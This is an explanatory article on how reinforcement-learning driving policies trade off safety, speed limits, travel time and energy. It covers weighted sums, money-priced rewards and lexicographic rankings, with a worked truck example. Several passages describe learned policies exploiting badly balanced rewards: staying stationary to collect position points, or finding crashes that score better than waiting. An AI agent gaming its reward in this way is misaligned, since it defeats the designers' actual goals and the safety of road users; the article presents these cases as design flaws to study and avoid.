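# Combining competing goals in driving policies: weighted, ranked and changing priorities among energy use, travel time and speed limits

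## The goals of a driving policy and why they conflict

A driving policy is the rule that maps what an automated vehicle observes to what it does. In current research the policy is usually a neural network, often trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The network controls a simulated vehicle, a formula called the reward function scores every moment of the drive, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to earn higher scores. The reward function has to cover everything the designers care about, which for a road vehicle means at least safety, traffic law, travel time, energy use and comfort. These goals conflict. A truck that drives faster arrives earlier but uses more energy, and above a certain speed it also breaks the law. Every reward function therefore determines how much of one goal the vehicle gives up for another, even if its designers never considered the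 trade-off.

### Learning to drive from a score

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up as a loop. At each time step, the policy observes its surroundings and selects an action. The simulator then moves the traffic forward, and the reward function scores what just happened with a single number, the reward. The sum of the rewards over a whole drive is the return. Over many drives, the training algorithm changes the network's parameters so that actions that led to a high return become more likely.

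Policies vary widely in what they observe. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers work in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Some of the policies it lists receive as few as four to six numbers, such as position, heading and speed, while others receive more than twenty, including the distances and relative speeds of neighbouring vehicles. Only some of the policies receive the speed limit. A policy that receives neither the limit nor a camera image of the signs can at best learn one fixed limit.

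A driving policy may output continuous values for steering and throttle, or choose from a short list of actions. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026), a study from Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology, uses a list of eight actions for a truck on a highway. The policy can set the time gap to the vehicle ahead at one, two or three seconds, raise or lower the desired speed by 1 m/s, change nothing, or change lane to the left or right. Conventional controllers then calculate the acceleration and steering.

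The other vehicles in a simulator often follow simple programmed rules, but they can instead be copies of the policy being trained. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) use this method, called self-play, on the map of a real city in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*.

Most researchers also discount the return, so that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In the truck study, the discount factor is 0.98 per step and a step usually lasts one second, so a reward one minute ahead counts for about 30 per cent of the same reward now. In pure reinforcement learning, designers can specify what good driving is only through the reward.

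### What the reward measures

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They find no industry standard that a designer could copy into a reward function for any of these categories, so research groups write their own formulas.

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty in the time step when a collision happens. It doesn't distinguish a near miss from passing at a safe distance, so many designers add a term for risk. A common measure of risk is the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), a study of cars approaching traffic lights, sets a penalty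 of (TTC/4)² − 1 whenever the TTC falls below four seconds. The penalty is zero at four seconds and reaches −1 at contact. A collision scores −50, a value the researchers chose by trial and error, while the other terms stay between −1 and +1. The truck study instead measures the collision penalty in money and sets it at 1,000 euros, the part of an insurance claim that the owner pays.

Traffic rules enter mostly through penalties for leaving the lane or exceeding the speed limit. The traffic-light study has a typical speed-limit term:

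r_speed = −((v − v_limit) / v_limit)² if v > v_limit, and 0 otherwise

Here v is the vehicle's speed. A car that drives 10 per cent over the limit loses 0.01 per time step, and one that drives 50 per cent over loses 0.25. Squaring the excess penalises gross speeding heavily and slight speeding very little. Graded penalties of some kind are the norm. Abouelazm and colleagues found that none of the publications they reviewed strictly enforced the limit.

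The obvious measure of progress is the distance gained along the route. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards each metre the car advances along the centre of its lane in each time step, and adds a term proportional to speed. Other designers subtract a small amount for every time step, or penalise any deviation from a target speed, often the speed limit. In the truck study, the cost of time is the cost of the driver, 50 euros an hour or about 1.4 cents a second. All these terms also affect safety, because a vehicle takes on risk when it starts to move. Some are so poorly balanced against the collision penalty that crashing into an obstacle scores better than waiting behind it.

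Energy is often missing altogether. Abouelazm and colleagues report that the rewards in their review consistently overlooked economic aspects, fuel efficiency among them. Where a designer does include energy, physics supplies the formula. On a flat road, the term of Pathare and colleagues is

r_energy = −C_el · F · v · Δt, with F = m·a + ½·ρ·C_d·A·v² + m·g·C_r

F is the force that drives the truck. Its first term accelerates the mass m at the rate a. The second overcomes air drag, which depends on the air density ρ, the truck's drag coefficient C_d and its frontal area A. The third overcomes rolling resistance, which depends on gravity g and the tyres' resistance coefficient C_r. Force times v·Δt, the distance covered in the time step, gives the energy used, and C_el is the price of electricity.

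Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In the traffic-light study, the acceleration penalty is the square root of the acceleration as a share of its maximum, so it rises steeply from zero, while the speeding penalty barely rises at first. Gentle braking can therefore incur a larger penalty than speeding, even though the study multiplies the speeding term by 2 and the acceleration term by only 0.3. Braking at one per cent of full force incurs a penalty of 0.03 per time step, more than twice the 0.013 for driving 8 per cent over the limit.

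### Sums, fronts and constraints

The training algorithm needs one number per time step, and the designers have several. The usual way to combine them, according to Li and colleagues, is a weighted sum:

r = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each r is the score on one goal, and each w is that goal's fixed weight. The ratio of two weights sets how much of one score makes up for losing a point on another. Most of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed add the terms without weights. This is the same as setting every weight to one, so the units used for each score implicitly set the priorities.

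Priorities are hard to read from explicit weights alone, because the effect of a coefficient also depends on the size of the term it multiplies and how often that term applies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a coefficient of 0.3 for exceeding the speed limit, 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision. This does not necessarily mean that idling is almost twelve times as bad as speeding.

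Some rewards multiply their terms instead of adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the progress made in each step by factors for speed, comfort, time to collision and other qualities, most of them between 0.1 and 1. Bad driving therefore shrinks the reward for progress without reversing its sign, though near-collisions and driving off the road also incur separate penalties. Progress is capped at the distance that the speed limit allows, so speeding doesn't increase the reward.

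Before choosing weights, a designer can discard any policy that another policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The remaining policies form the Pareto front, where any gain on one goal means a loss on another. To pick one of them, somebody has to state a preference among the goals.

A designer can treat a goal as a constraint instead of trading it off against the others. For example, instead of adding a penalty for speeding to the reward, the designer caps the amount of speeding and looks for the policy with the highest return that stays within the cap. In the standard version that Li and colleagues describe, the constraint applies to the expected total over a drive, so a policy may still break the rule occasionally as long as that total stays under the threshold. Stricter methods check every step. In the truck study,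 a filter removes lane changes from the available actions whenever the gaps to the surrounding vehicles are too small, regardless of their reward.

### A truck on a highway

The truck study also supplies a case simple enough to work out by hand. Its truck is a tractor with a semitrailer, weighs 44 tonnes and runs on electricity, and has to cover 3,000 metres of flat highway. If the road is empty and the truck holds a constant speed v, in metres per second, the acceleration part of the energy formula drops out and the cost of each metre is

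c(v) = T/v + R + D·v²

T is the price of a second of the driver's time, and T/v falls as the truck speeds up because each metre takes less time. R is the cost of rolling resistance, which is the same at any speed. D·v² is the cost of air drag.

The appendices of the study give the values. At 50 euros an hour, T is 0.01389 euros per second. Rolling resistance is 44,000 × 9.81 × 0.006, or about 2,590 newtons. For air drag, an air density of 1.2 kg/m³, a drag coefficient of 0.6 and a frontal area of 10 m² give 3.6·v² newtons. One newton over one metre is one joule, a kilowatt-hour contains 3.6 million joules, and electricity costs 0.5 euros per kilowatt-hour. In euros per metre, then:

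c(v) = 0.01389/v + 0.00036 + 0.0000005·v²

The cost is lowest where a small increase in speed saves as much in driver costs as it adds in drag costs, which happens when T/v² = 2·D·v. Solving for v gives the cube root of T/(2D), which is 24.04 m/s, or about 87 km/h. The trip then costs 3.68 euros. Both figures agree with the analytical optimum that Pathare and colleagues report, so the short formula captures their cost model for an empty road. Rolling resistance does not affect the best speed because it adds the same cost per metre at any speed.

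The same formula gives the cost of the trip at other speeds (the last digits may not add up because of rounding):

| Speed | Time for 3,000 m | Driver (€) | Energy (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 180 s | 2.500 | 1.496 | 3.996 |
| 70 km/h | 154 s | 2.143 | 1.646 | 3.789 |
| 80 km/h | 135 s | 1.875 | 1.820 | 3.695 |
| 86.5 km/h (cheapest) | 125 s | 1.733 | 1.946 | 3.679 |
| 90 km/h (top speed) | 120 s | 1.667 | 2.017 | 3.683 |

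The reward in the study has no term for speed limits. Suppose, for illustration, that trucks on this highway may drive no faster than 80 km/h. The cheapest speed would then be illegal, and the three goals would conflict. Energy use is lowest at the slowest speed in the table, and travel time is shortest at the fastest. The law rules out speeds above 80 km/h but gives no reason to prefer one permitted speed over another.

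None of the five speeds dominates another, because driving faster saves time but uses more energy. This remains true if compliance with the speed limit is added as a third goal. Although 90 km/h is illegal, it stays on the Pareto front because it is the fastest option. Treating the limit as a constraint instead rules out every speed above 80 km/h. Total cost falls as the truck's speed rises towards 87 km/h, so the legal speed with the lowest total cost is 80 km/h.

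Obeying the speed limit adds only 1.6 cents to the operator's bill for the 3,000 metres and ten seconds to the trip, or about 50 cents and just under six minutes per 100 kilometres. The energy saved offsets most of the cost of the driver's extra time. But speeding is still slightly cheaper, so a policy that minimises cost will speed unless the designers add something to prevent it.

There are three main ways to resolve the conflict between these goals. The first is to add a penalty for speeding to travel time and energy use in one weighted sum, and choose the speed with the lowest total. The second is a strict ranking, or lexicographic order, which puts the law first and compares time and energy only between speeds that are equally legal. The third keeps the weights but lets them change with the traffic, the user or the stage of training, as Pathare and colleagues do with a single policy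 that takes the weights as an input.

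## The case for one weighted sum with a price for every goal

The case for a weighted sum starts from the fact that driving always involves trading risk against other goals. An operator who sends out a truck accepts some risk of a crash in return for a delivery, and every choice of speed or following distance changes how much time the truck gains for how much risk. Designers should therefore write down how much added risk they accept for a given time saving, so that an insurer or a regulator can read the figure and dispute it. People already make this trade without numbers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that drivers sometimes refuse to set out in severe weather because a collision is too likely.

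Giving crash risk the same weight relative to travel time in every situation also avoids waste. Suppose a policy gives up ten seconds to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a crash when it merges, but only one second to avoid the same risk when it overtakes. If it merged slightly less cautiously and overtook slightly more cautiously, the vehicle would be safer overall and take no longer.

### The expected-utility argument

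John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this argument its formal version in the 1940s. Their theory concerns choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A driving policy is a lottery in this sense, because the same policy can produce an uneventful drive one day and a crash the next. The theory assumes that a rational person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

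- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the person prefers.
- Continuity: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise.

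*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the resulting theorem for a finite set of outcomes. Preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. One number per outcome is therefore enough to represent a designer's preferences if they satisfy the axioms, however many goals the designer has.

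Continuity matters most for driving. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies it as the axiom that makes a single number sufficient, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes it as the existence of a break-even point. In symbols, the break-even probability satisfies

u(B) = p·u(C) + (1 − p)·u(A)

Knox and colleagues use such break-even points to check published rewards, with A as a crash, B as a parked vehicle and C as a safe arrival. In the truck study, Pathare and colleagues set the operator's revenue at 4.41 euros per trip, 20 per cent above the lowest possible cost, so a perfect trip earns a profit of about 0.73 euros. A crash costs 1,000 euros and a parked truck costs nothing. Driving and parking are therefore equally good if the truck crashes once in about 1,370 trips, or once every 4,100 kilometres, and driving is better at any lower crash rate.

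Few people would accept a truck that crashes that often. But the price is explicit, so anyone can see its flaw. The 1,000 euros cover only the operator's share of an insurance claim, not the harm to other people.

If safety ranks strictly above delivery, any chance of a crash above zero makes parking the truck better than driving it, however valuable the load. Driving always carries some chance of a crash. On this argument, a designer who rejects continuity for crashes, the assumption that a small enough chance of a crash is worth accepting to make a delivery, never has a reason to let the truck drive.

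The theorem justifies scoring a drive with a single number, but calculating that number as a weighted sum is a further modelling choice. The theorem's outcomes are whole drives, whereas a reward function scores single time steps. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that adding up step-by-step rewards is enough only if preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. Without it, the reward needs an extra multiplier at each step. The theorem also doesn't imply that the goals within a reward should be added together. Knox and colleagues give the example of a drive that counts as a success only if the vehicle reaches its destination without a collision. A sum of separate scores for arrival and safety cannot express this exactly.

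Independence is also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it excludes risk-sensitive objectives. The standard counterexample is the Allais paradox, in which many people pay more to eliminate a small risk than to reduce a larger risk by the same amount. If an operator feels this way about crashes, no expected sum of rewards can represent their preferences.

### Rewards in money

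Weights are hard to choose when the goals have different units, such as seconds, joules and collisions. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every goal in money. The scores can then be added without weights, and the return is how much the drive changes expected net profit, summed over everyone it affects. Researchers had already used such rewards for stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of none for driving.

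The truck's operator knows some of the prices from invoices, such as the cost of an hour of the driver's time or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The risk of death also has an official price in many countries, the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If people pay 116 dollars each to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is 11.6 million dollars, the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2020. If this amount were subtracted from the truck's reward for a fatal crash, counting a dollar as a euro, the break-even point would move from one crash in 1,370 trips to one fatal crash in about 16 million trips.

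Other goals are hard to price, as Knox and colleagues found when they tried to define three of them. If progress is rewarded by the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway gets as much reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. The value of being dropped off somewhere also depends on what the passenger wants to do there. Someone going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just want a snack.

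Breaking the law leads to fines, lost time and sometimes prison, which have no common unit, and it also burdens the police and the courts. A designer who includes this burden has to avoid counting it again in the price of a collision. Passenger experience is hard to measure with surveys because people report their own feelings unreliably. Knox and colleagues suggest that it may be better to observe whether passengers use the service again.

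The truck reward is a working instance of the proposal, although it counts only the operator's money. With equal weights on its parts, it is the profit from each step:

r = revenue on arrival − 1,000 euros on collision − driver cost − energy cost

An earlier experiment by the same team shows that correct prices may still be hard to learn from. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a somewhat lighter truck on a 2,200-metre drive with nearly the same reward. A perfect drive would have earned a profit of 0.46 euros, but the trained truck averaged 2.4 m/s and reached its destination in only 3.6 per cent of drives. When the researchers multiplied the revenue on arrival by 36, it averaged 18.2 m/s and arrived in 98.8 per cent of drives. Its energy and driver costs were then 3.58 euros per drive,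 compared with 3.85 euros for the simulator's built-in driving model.

The faster truck is also better by the true prices. It crashed or left the road in 0.8 per cent of drives, against 3 per cent for the slow one. If each of these events costs 1,000 euros and near misses cost nothing, the faster truck loses about 9 euros per drive and the slow one about 37. The fault therefore lay with the training algorithm, which failed to find the better policy, and not with the prices. The team also raised the share of completed drives from 2.5 to 73 per cent without inflating revenue, by dividing the driver and energy costs by the distance covered in each step. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers keep such training aids separate from the true reward and report the results for both.

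### The price that holds the truck at 80 km/h

In the worked example, the truck's cheapest speed v* on the empty highway is 24.04 m/s, above the assumed limit of 22.22 m/s (80 km/h). Suppose the designer adds a linear penalty of k euros per metre travelled for each m/s above the limit.

When the truck goes slightly faster than the limit, each extra m/s saves T/v_limit² in driver costs per metre and adds 2·D·v_limit in drag costs. The penalty holds the truck at the limit if it is larger than the difference. Driver savings and drag costs cancel out at the cheapest speed, so 2·D equals T/v*³, and the condition becomes

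k > T · (1/v_limit² − v_limit/v*³)

If the driver's time is priced at 0.01389 euros per second, the term in brackets is 0.002025 − 0.001600 = 0.000425, and k must exceed 0.0000059 euros. That is 0.59 cents per kilometre for each m/s above the limit, or 1.8 cents over the 3,000 metres. Each further increase in speed saves less than the last, so a penalty that outweighs the saving at the limit also does so at every higher speed. If k is half the threshold, the cheapest speed is about 83 km/h. The threshold rises and falls with the price of time.

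If the reward function applies the speeding penalty every second, the same calculation gives about 47 cents an hour for each m/s above the limit. This is tiny next to the driver's 50 euros an hour because the energy cost already provides most of the incentive to slow the truck down.

The shape of the penalty matters as much as its weight. No finite weight on a squared penalty, like the one in the traffic-light study, would hold the truck at exactly 80 km/h, because a small enough excess always lowers the rest of the sum by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger weight only brings the speed with the lowest total closer to the limit.

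In practice, the designer should also set the penalty well above the threshold. In the newer truck study, the cheapest successful policy that Pathare and colleagues trained for an empty road cost about 3.74 euros per trip, 6 cents more than the theoretical minimum. The truck gains only 1.6 cents from speeding, so a penalty just above the threshold would change the return by less than the error left after training.

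Real fines may fall short of the threshold. The truck saves about half a cent per kilometre by driving at its cheapest speed instead of at the limit. A flat fine of 100 euros, for example, would cancel this saving only if the police caught the truck at least once every 19,000 kilometres.

### Prices from behaviour and from language models

Designers can also infer prices from how people drive. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would make recorded drives the best choice. The truck's cost model is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose an experienced driver cares about the same costs as the operator and holds 83 km/h where the limit is 80. The saving from going slightly faster must then equal the driver's price for speeding, which is about 0.31 cents per kilometre for each extra m/s. That is roughly half the price that would hold the truck at the limit.

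A reward learned this way therefore includes the drivers' tolerance for breaking the law. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) note in *CaRL*, a study of learned driving in two simulators, that people often exceed the speed limit slightly to make faster progress. In nuPlan, a simulator built from real traffic data, recorded human drivers score about 96 out of 100 for keeping to the limit, while a planner made of hand-written rules scores 99.8.

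Other methods fit a reward to people's comparisons of pairs of drives, or use a designer's hand-tuned rewards for several situations as evidence of what the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues point out that these methods traditionally learn only the weights, so somebody still has to choose the goals. A neural network can represent the whole reward instead, but it is then harder to see how much weight each goal gets, which was one of the reasons for giving each goal an explicit weight. There also seems to be no way to check a learned reward without already knowing the right one.

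A language model can write the reward function as code. The designer describes good driving in words, the model proposes terms and weights, and after a training run it can revise them based on how the policy drove. This speeds up the trial and error that most designers already use to tune their weights. But it doesn't provide evidence of what a minute or a collision is worth, so the model's weights need the same scrutiny as a designer's own guesses.

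### CaRL: one number with fewer prices

Jaeger and colleagues, a group at the University of Tübingen, keep a single number but drop most of the added terms. The only thing their reward pays for is progress along the route:

r = RC · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current time step, so the rewards for a whole drive add up to at most 100. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward while the car breaks a soft rule. The speeding factor falls linearly from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. A predicted collision within one second halves the reward, and harsh driving can reduce it by up to half. Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane reduces it to zero.

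Serious violations, such as a collision or running a red light, end the drive, so the car can earn no more reward. For these two violations, the car also loses one point, which is the T in the formula.

For the truck, this speeding factor is far stricter than the threshold price. At 81 km/h the truck covers 1.25 per cent more road per second than at 80, but the reward per metre is 12.5 per cent lower. Speeding therefore reduces the truck's reward, however impatient the policy is.

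The group's main evidence against added terms comes from CARLA. They compared their reward with the one used by Roach, a widely used learned planner, which adds up scores for speed, position and orientation. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The group also varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded time steps used for each network update, because larger mini-batches make it easier to spread training over many machines.

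| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (added terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (progress times factors) | 21 | 38 |

With Roach's reward and the larger mini-batch, training got stuck on a policy that left the car stationary on many routes, because a stationary car still earns points for good position and orientation. CaRL's reward gives no such points. But the best results for the two rewards, 34 and 38, are fairly close. The score rose much more, to 64, with training on 300 million time steps instead of 10 million. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and PlanT, which learns by imitation, scored 62. A rule-based planner scored highest, at 73, but it received information about upcoming scenarios that the others lacked.

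On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. The best earlier purely learned planner scored 89.6 and 82.7, and the best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. The researchers then tried a weighted sum of the scores for progress, time to collision, speeding and comfort, using nuPlan's own ratio of 5:5:4:2, and trained on twice as much data. The nuPlan scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1, above the rule-based planner's on both tests.

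They still don't recommend this reward in general, because it made driving in CARLA worse in preliminary experiments. Cars in nuPlan start at the speed of the recorded human driver, so a policy can't settle into standing still. These results suggest that added terms can make a reward hard to learn from, especially when a stationary car can earn points, but they don't show that a weighted sum gives goals the wrong priorities.

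CaRL also avoids some of the weights that are hardest to set. It has no term for energy, and time matters only because the algorithm discounts later rewards. An operator who wants to balance electricity costs against wages would have to add terms for energy and travel time. All the tests took place in simulation, with complete information about the surroundings, and did not include the particular problems of high-speed highway driving.

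### Goals that should not be for sale

Critics object that putting a price on speeding makes it acceptable whenever the benefit is large enough. A truck with a sufficiently urgent load should then speed, although legislators who set a limit of 80 km/h meant to prohibit driving faster. For safety, the objection is also about fairness. A pedestrian bears part of the risk of a faster truck and gets none of the time saved, but a sum over all stakeholders does not show who bears the risk and who benefits. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a reward function can only encode goals that are comparable and share a common measure. Someone who thinks that a life and an hour have no common measure cannot express that view as a reward.

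Defenders of the weighted sum reply that a vehicle must act at every moment, even if its designers consider the goals incomparable. Choosing a faster and riskier policy over a slower and safer one implies an upper bound on the weight given to risk relative to travel time, and the opposite choice implies a lower bound. These bounds exist whether or not the designers choose to examine them.

A goal in a weighted sum can still have enough weight that other goals rarely override it. Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted reward for saving fuel should hardly affect the number of collisions, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more. They are answering the worry that such a reward might discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Defenders of the weighted sum can add that an absolute ban is sometimes wrong. For example, Jaeger and colleagues deliberately let their car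 exceed the speed limit when that avoids a collision.

This reply is stronger for risk than for the speed limit. Every policy has to accept some risk, because no vehicle can drive without it. But a truck on an empty highway can always stay at or below 80 km/h, and it gives up very little by doing so. A designer can refuse to trade the limit against time and energy there and still have a truck that delivers its load.

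## The case for a strict ranking of goals

Supporters of a strict ranking argue that some goals should never be traded for others. In their view, no amount of saved time justifies a collision, so a policy should compare travel times only between options that are equally safe. A weighted sum with a large penalty for collisions still allows a big enough time saving to outweigh that penalty, whereas a ranking rules this out.

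They also argue that people agree more readily on the order of goals than on exchange rates between them. Most people would accept that a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a pedestrian, but not to arrive earlier. Few could say how many seconds of delay are worth one metre across the marking. A ranking also needs no weights, which Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* because the right values differ between traffic scenarios and engineers easily misinterpret them.

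The claim about agreement is more plausible for the top of the ranking than for the rest. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed rankings for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. They put human safety first and regard all the other priorities as open to discussion.

A strict ranking is also easier to audit than a weighted sum. If a car crosses a solid line, an investigator can check whether staying behind it would have broken a higher-ranked rule. If not, the car violated its specification. Under a weighted sum, the investigator would have to reconstruct every score and weight to find out whether crossing the line was justified. However, *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that ranked rules capture priorities while the car drives but still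 need explicit documentation during development. It adds that Censi and colleagues do not explain how to select the right set of rules for a situation.

### Lexicographic order and slack

A strict ranking of goals is a lexicographic order, so called because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose each option has a list of violation scores q = (q₁, …, q_N), with the most important goal first and lower scores better. Then q ranks ahead of q′ if there is a position k such that

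qᵢ = q′ᵢ for all i < k, and q_k < q′_k

A strict ranking compares two options goal by goal, in order of priority, and the first difference decides. For example, suppose the truck's goals are collisions, speeding and travel time, in that order. On the empty highway, driving at the 80 km/h limit gives (0, 0, 135 s), while driving at 86.5 km/h, which is 1.8 m/s too fast, gives (0, 1.8, 125 s). The options tie on collisions, and the legal speed is better on speeding, so the ten seconds saved by driving faster don't affect the choice.

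The same idea applies to policies, with expected returns in place of violation scores. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected return of policy π on goal i, and let Π₀ be the set of all policies. Each goal in turn then narrows the set:

Πᵢ = {π in Πᵢ₋₁ : max Jᵢ − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ}

Here max Jᵢ is the best return on goal i that any policy still in the set achieves. The slack εᵢ is the loss on goal i that the designer tolerates so that lower-ranked goals can affect the choice of policy. If every εᵢ is zero, the ranking is strict.

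In a strict ranking, a lower goal affects the choice only when options tie on every goal above it. Ranking the speed limit first leaves room for other goals, because all legal speeds tie with a violation of zero. But if a designer ranks energy use strictly above travel time, travel time will hardly ever matter, because two different speeds rarely use exactly the same amount of energy.

### Goal by goal: the Wray model

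*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) showed how to compute a policy for ranked goals when actions have uncertain results. Its example is a semi-autonomous car that can drive itself on main roads and highways but needs a human driver everywhere else. The driver wants to arrive quickly and to avoid the effort of driving manually. At each intersection, the policy chooses the next road and, where the road allows it, whether to switch on autonomous mode.

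The method assumes that the designer knows the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. It extends value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes how good each action is by working back from its consequences. With several ranked goals, it proceeds as follows:

1. For the top goal, calculate the value of every action in every state: Q₁(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · (R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·V₁(s′)), summed over the possible next states s′. R₁ is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and V₁(s′) the value of the best action in the next state. Repeat until the values settle.
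2. In each state, discard every action whose value is more than η₁ below the best.
3. Calculate the values for the second goal in the same way, using only the actions that remain, and discard again.
4. Continue down the ranking. The last goal picks the action from whatever is left.

The tolerance per decision, ηᵢ, must be much smaller than the slack for the whole trip, δᵢ, because small losses add up. If every decision loses ηᵢ, the discounted total is ηᵢ·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ηᵢ/(1 − γ). Wray and colleagues therefore set ηᵢ = (1 − γ)·δᵢ, which guarantees that the total loss stays within δᵢ. With a discount factor of 0.98, a slack of ten seconds allows a loss of only 0.2 seconds per decision. This is a worst-case bound, and Wray and colleagues note that a designer can relax it in practice.

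The order of the goals can also depend on the state. When the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, with ten seconds of slack so that the policy can favour roads that allow autonomous driving. When the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving comes first. In the model, an attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each step. On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the policy sends an attentive driver along a fairly direct route and a tired driver along a longer route on which the car can drive itself.

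With two orders, the algorithm updates the states in one group while holding the values of the other group fixed, and then switches. The proof that this process converges relies on the assumption that the group with the largest remaining error settles first and then stays fixed. This can happen when one group contains the destination and the values in the other group depend on it, but a designer cannot assume it in every problem.

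Ranking the goals added fairly little computation. On the largest map, New York City with 3,608 states, the ranked method took 16,219 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 14,522 seconds for a weighted sum. The largest gap was in Austin, where the ranked method took more than four times as long. A graphics processor cut the New York time to 526 seconds.

Wray and colleagues included slack because they consider a strict order too rigid. A strict order would forbid accepting a minimal risk in return for a large cost reduction, which is the kind of trade that supporters of weighting want to allow. A designer who allows slack has to choose some numbers, but each is in the units of its own goal. "Up to ten seconds longer" is easier to discuss than how many seconds a minute of manual driving is worth.

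### Learning a ranking by trial and error

A policy trained in a traffic simulator usually has no table of transition probabilities, so it has to learn from experience how to meet ranked goals. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for doing this.

The value-based algorithm keeps a separate estimate of each action's value for each goal. To choose an action, it keeps those within a tolerance τ of the best on the first goal. It then narrows these to the ones within τ of the best on the second goal, continues through the remaining goals, and picks at random from the actions left. It occasionally tries a random action instead, to explore. After each step it updates all the estimates, and the estimate for a lower goal assumes that future actions will also respect the higher goals.

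Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards stay within fixed bounds.
- Every goal has a discount factor below one, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, which also requires the algorithm to try every action in every state infinitely often.
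- The tolerance τ is above zero but smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions, for every goal and in every state.

They call the last condition quite strong, because in general nobody can determine the smallest gap before training. The condition presumably concerns only actions whose values differ. Read literally, it would also exclude exact ties, and without ties the lower goals would never matter. For the truck, the first condition already fails, since speeds and distances vary continuously.

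A weaker guarantee holds for any tolerance τ. The eventual loss on each of the two highest goals is at most τ/(1 − γ), the same sum that appears in the Wray model. With a discount factor γ of 0.98, this bound is 50τ.

The second family of algorithms adjusts a policy network directly. It improves the network on the first goal, and on the second under the constraint that performance on the first does not fall by more than a small tolerance. Each constraint has a multiplier that rises when the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy satisfies it with a margin. The algorithms train on all the goals at once but learn the lower-ranked ones more slowly. They have the same convergence guarantees as the standard algorithms they build on. Depending on the standard algorithm, they may reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

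In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer has to set the cap on cost in advance. No policy can meet the cap if it is too low, and the policy may incur cost right up to the cap if it is too high. With a ranking, the algorithm looks for the lowest cost it can achieve, which suits a designer who wants the safest possible policy but doesn't know how safe that is.

Skalse and colleagues compared three of their ranked algorithms with three constrained ones in small simulated tasks. In a pole-balancing task, where leaving a safe region was penalised, all three ranked algorithms and two of the constrained ones learned fairly safe behaviour. Of these five, the value-based ranked algorithm earned the most reward. In a grid with unsafe squares, where random pushes could move the agent off course, the same algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward, like a truck that avoids every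 crash by staying parked. The other two ranked algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained ones and earned more reward than those two.

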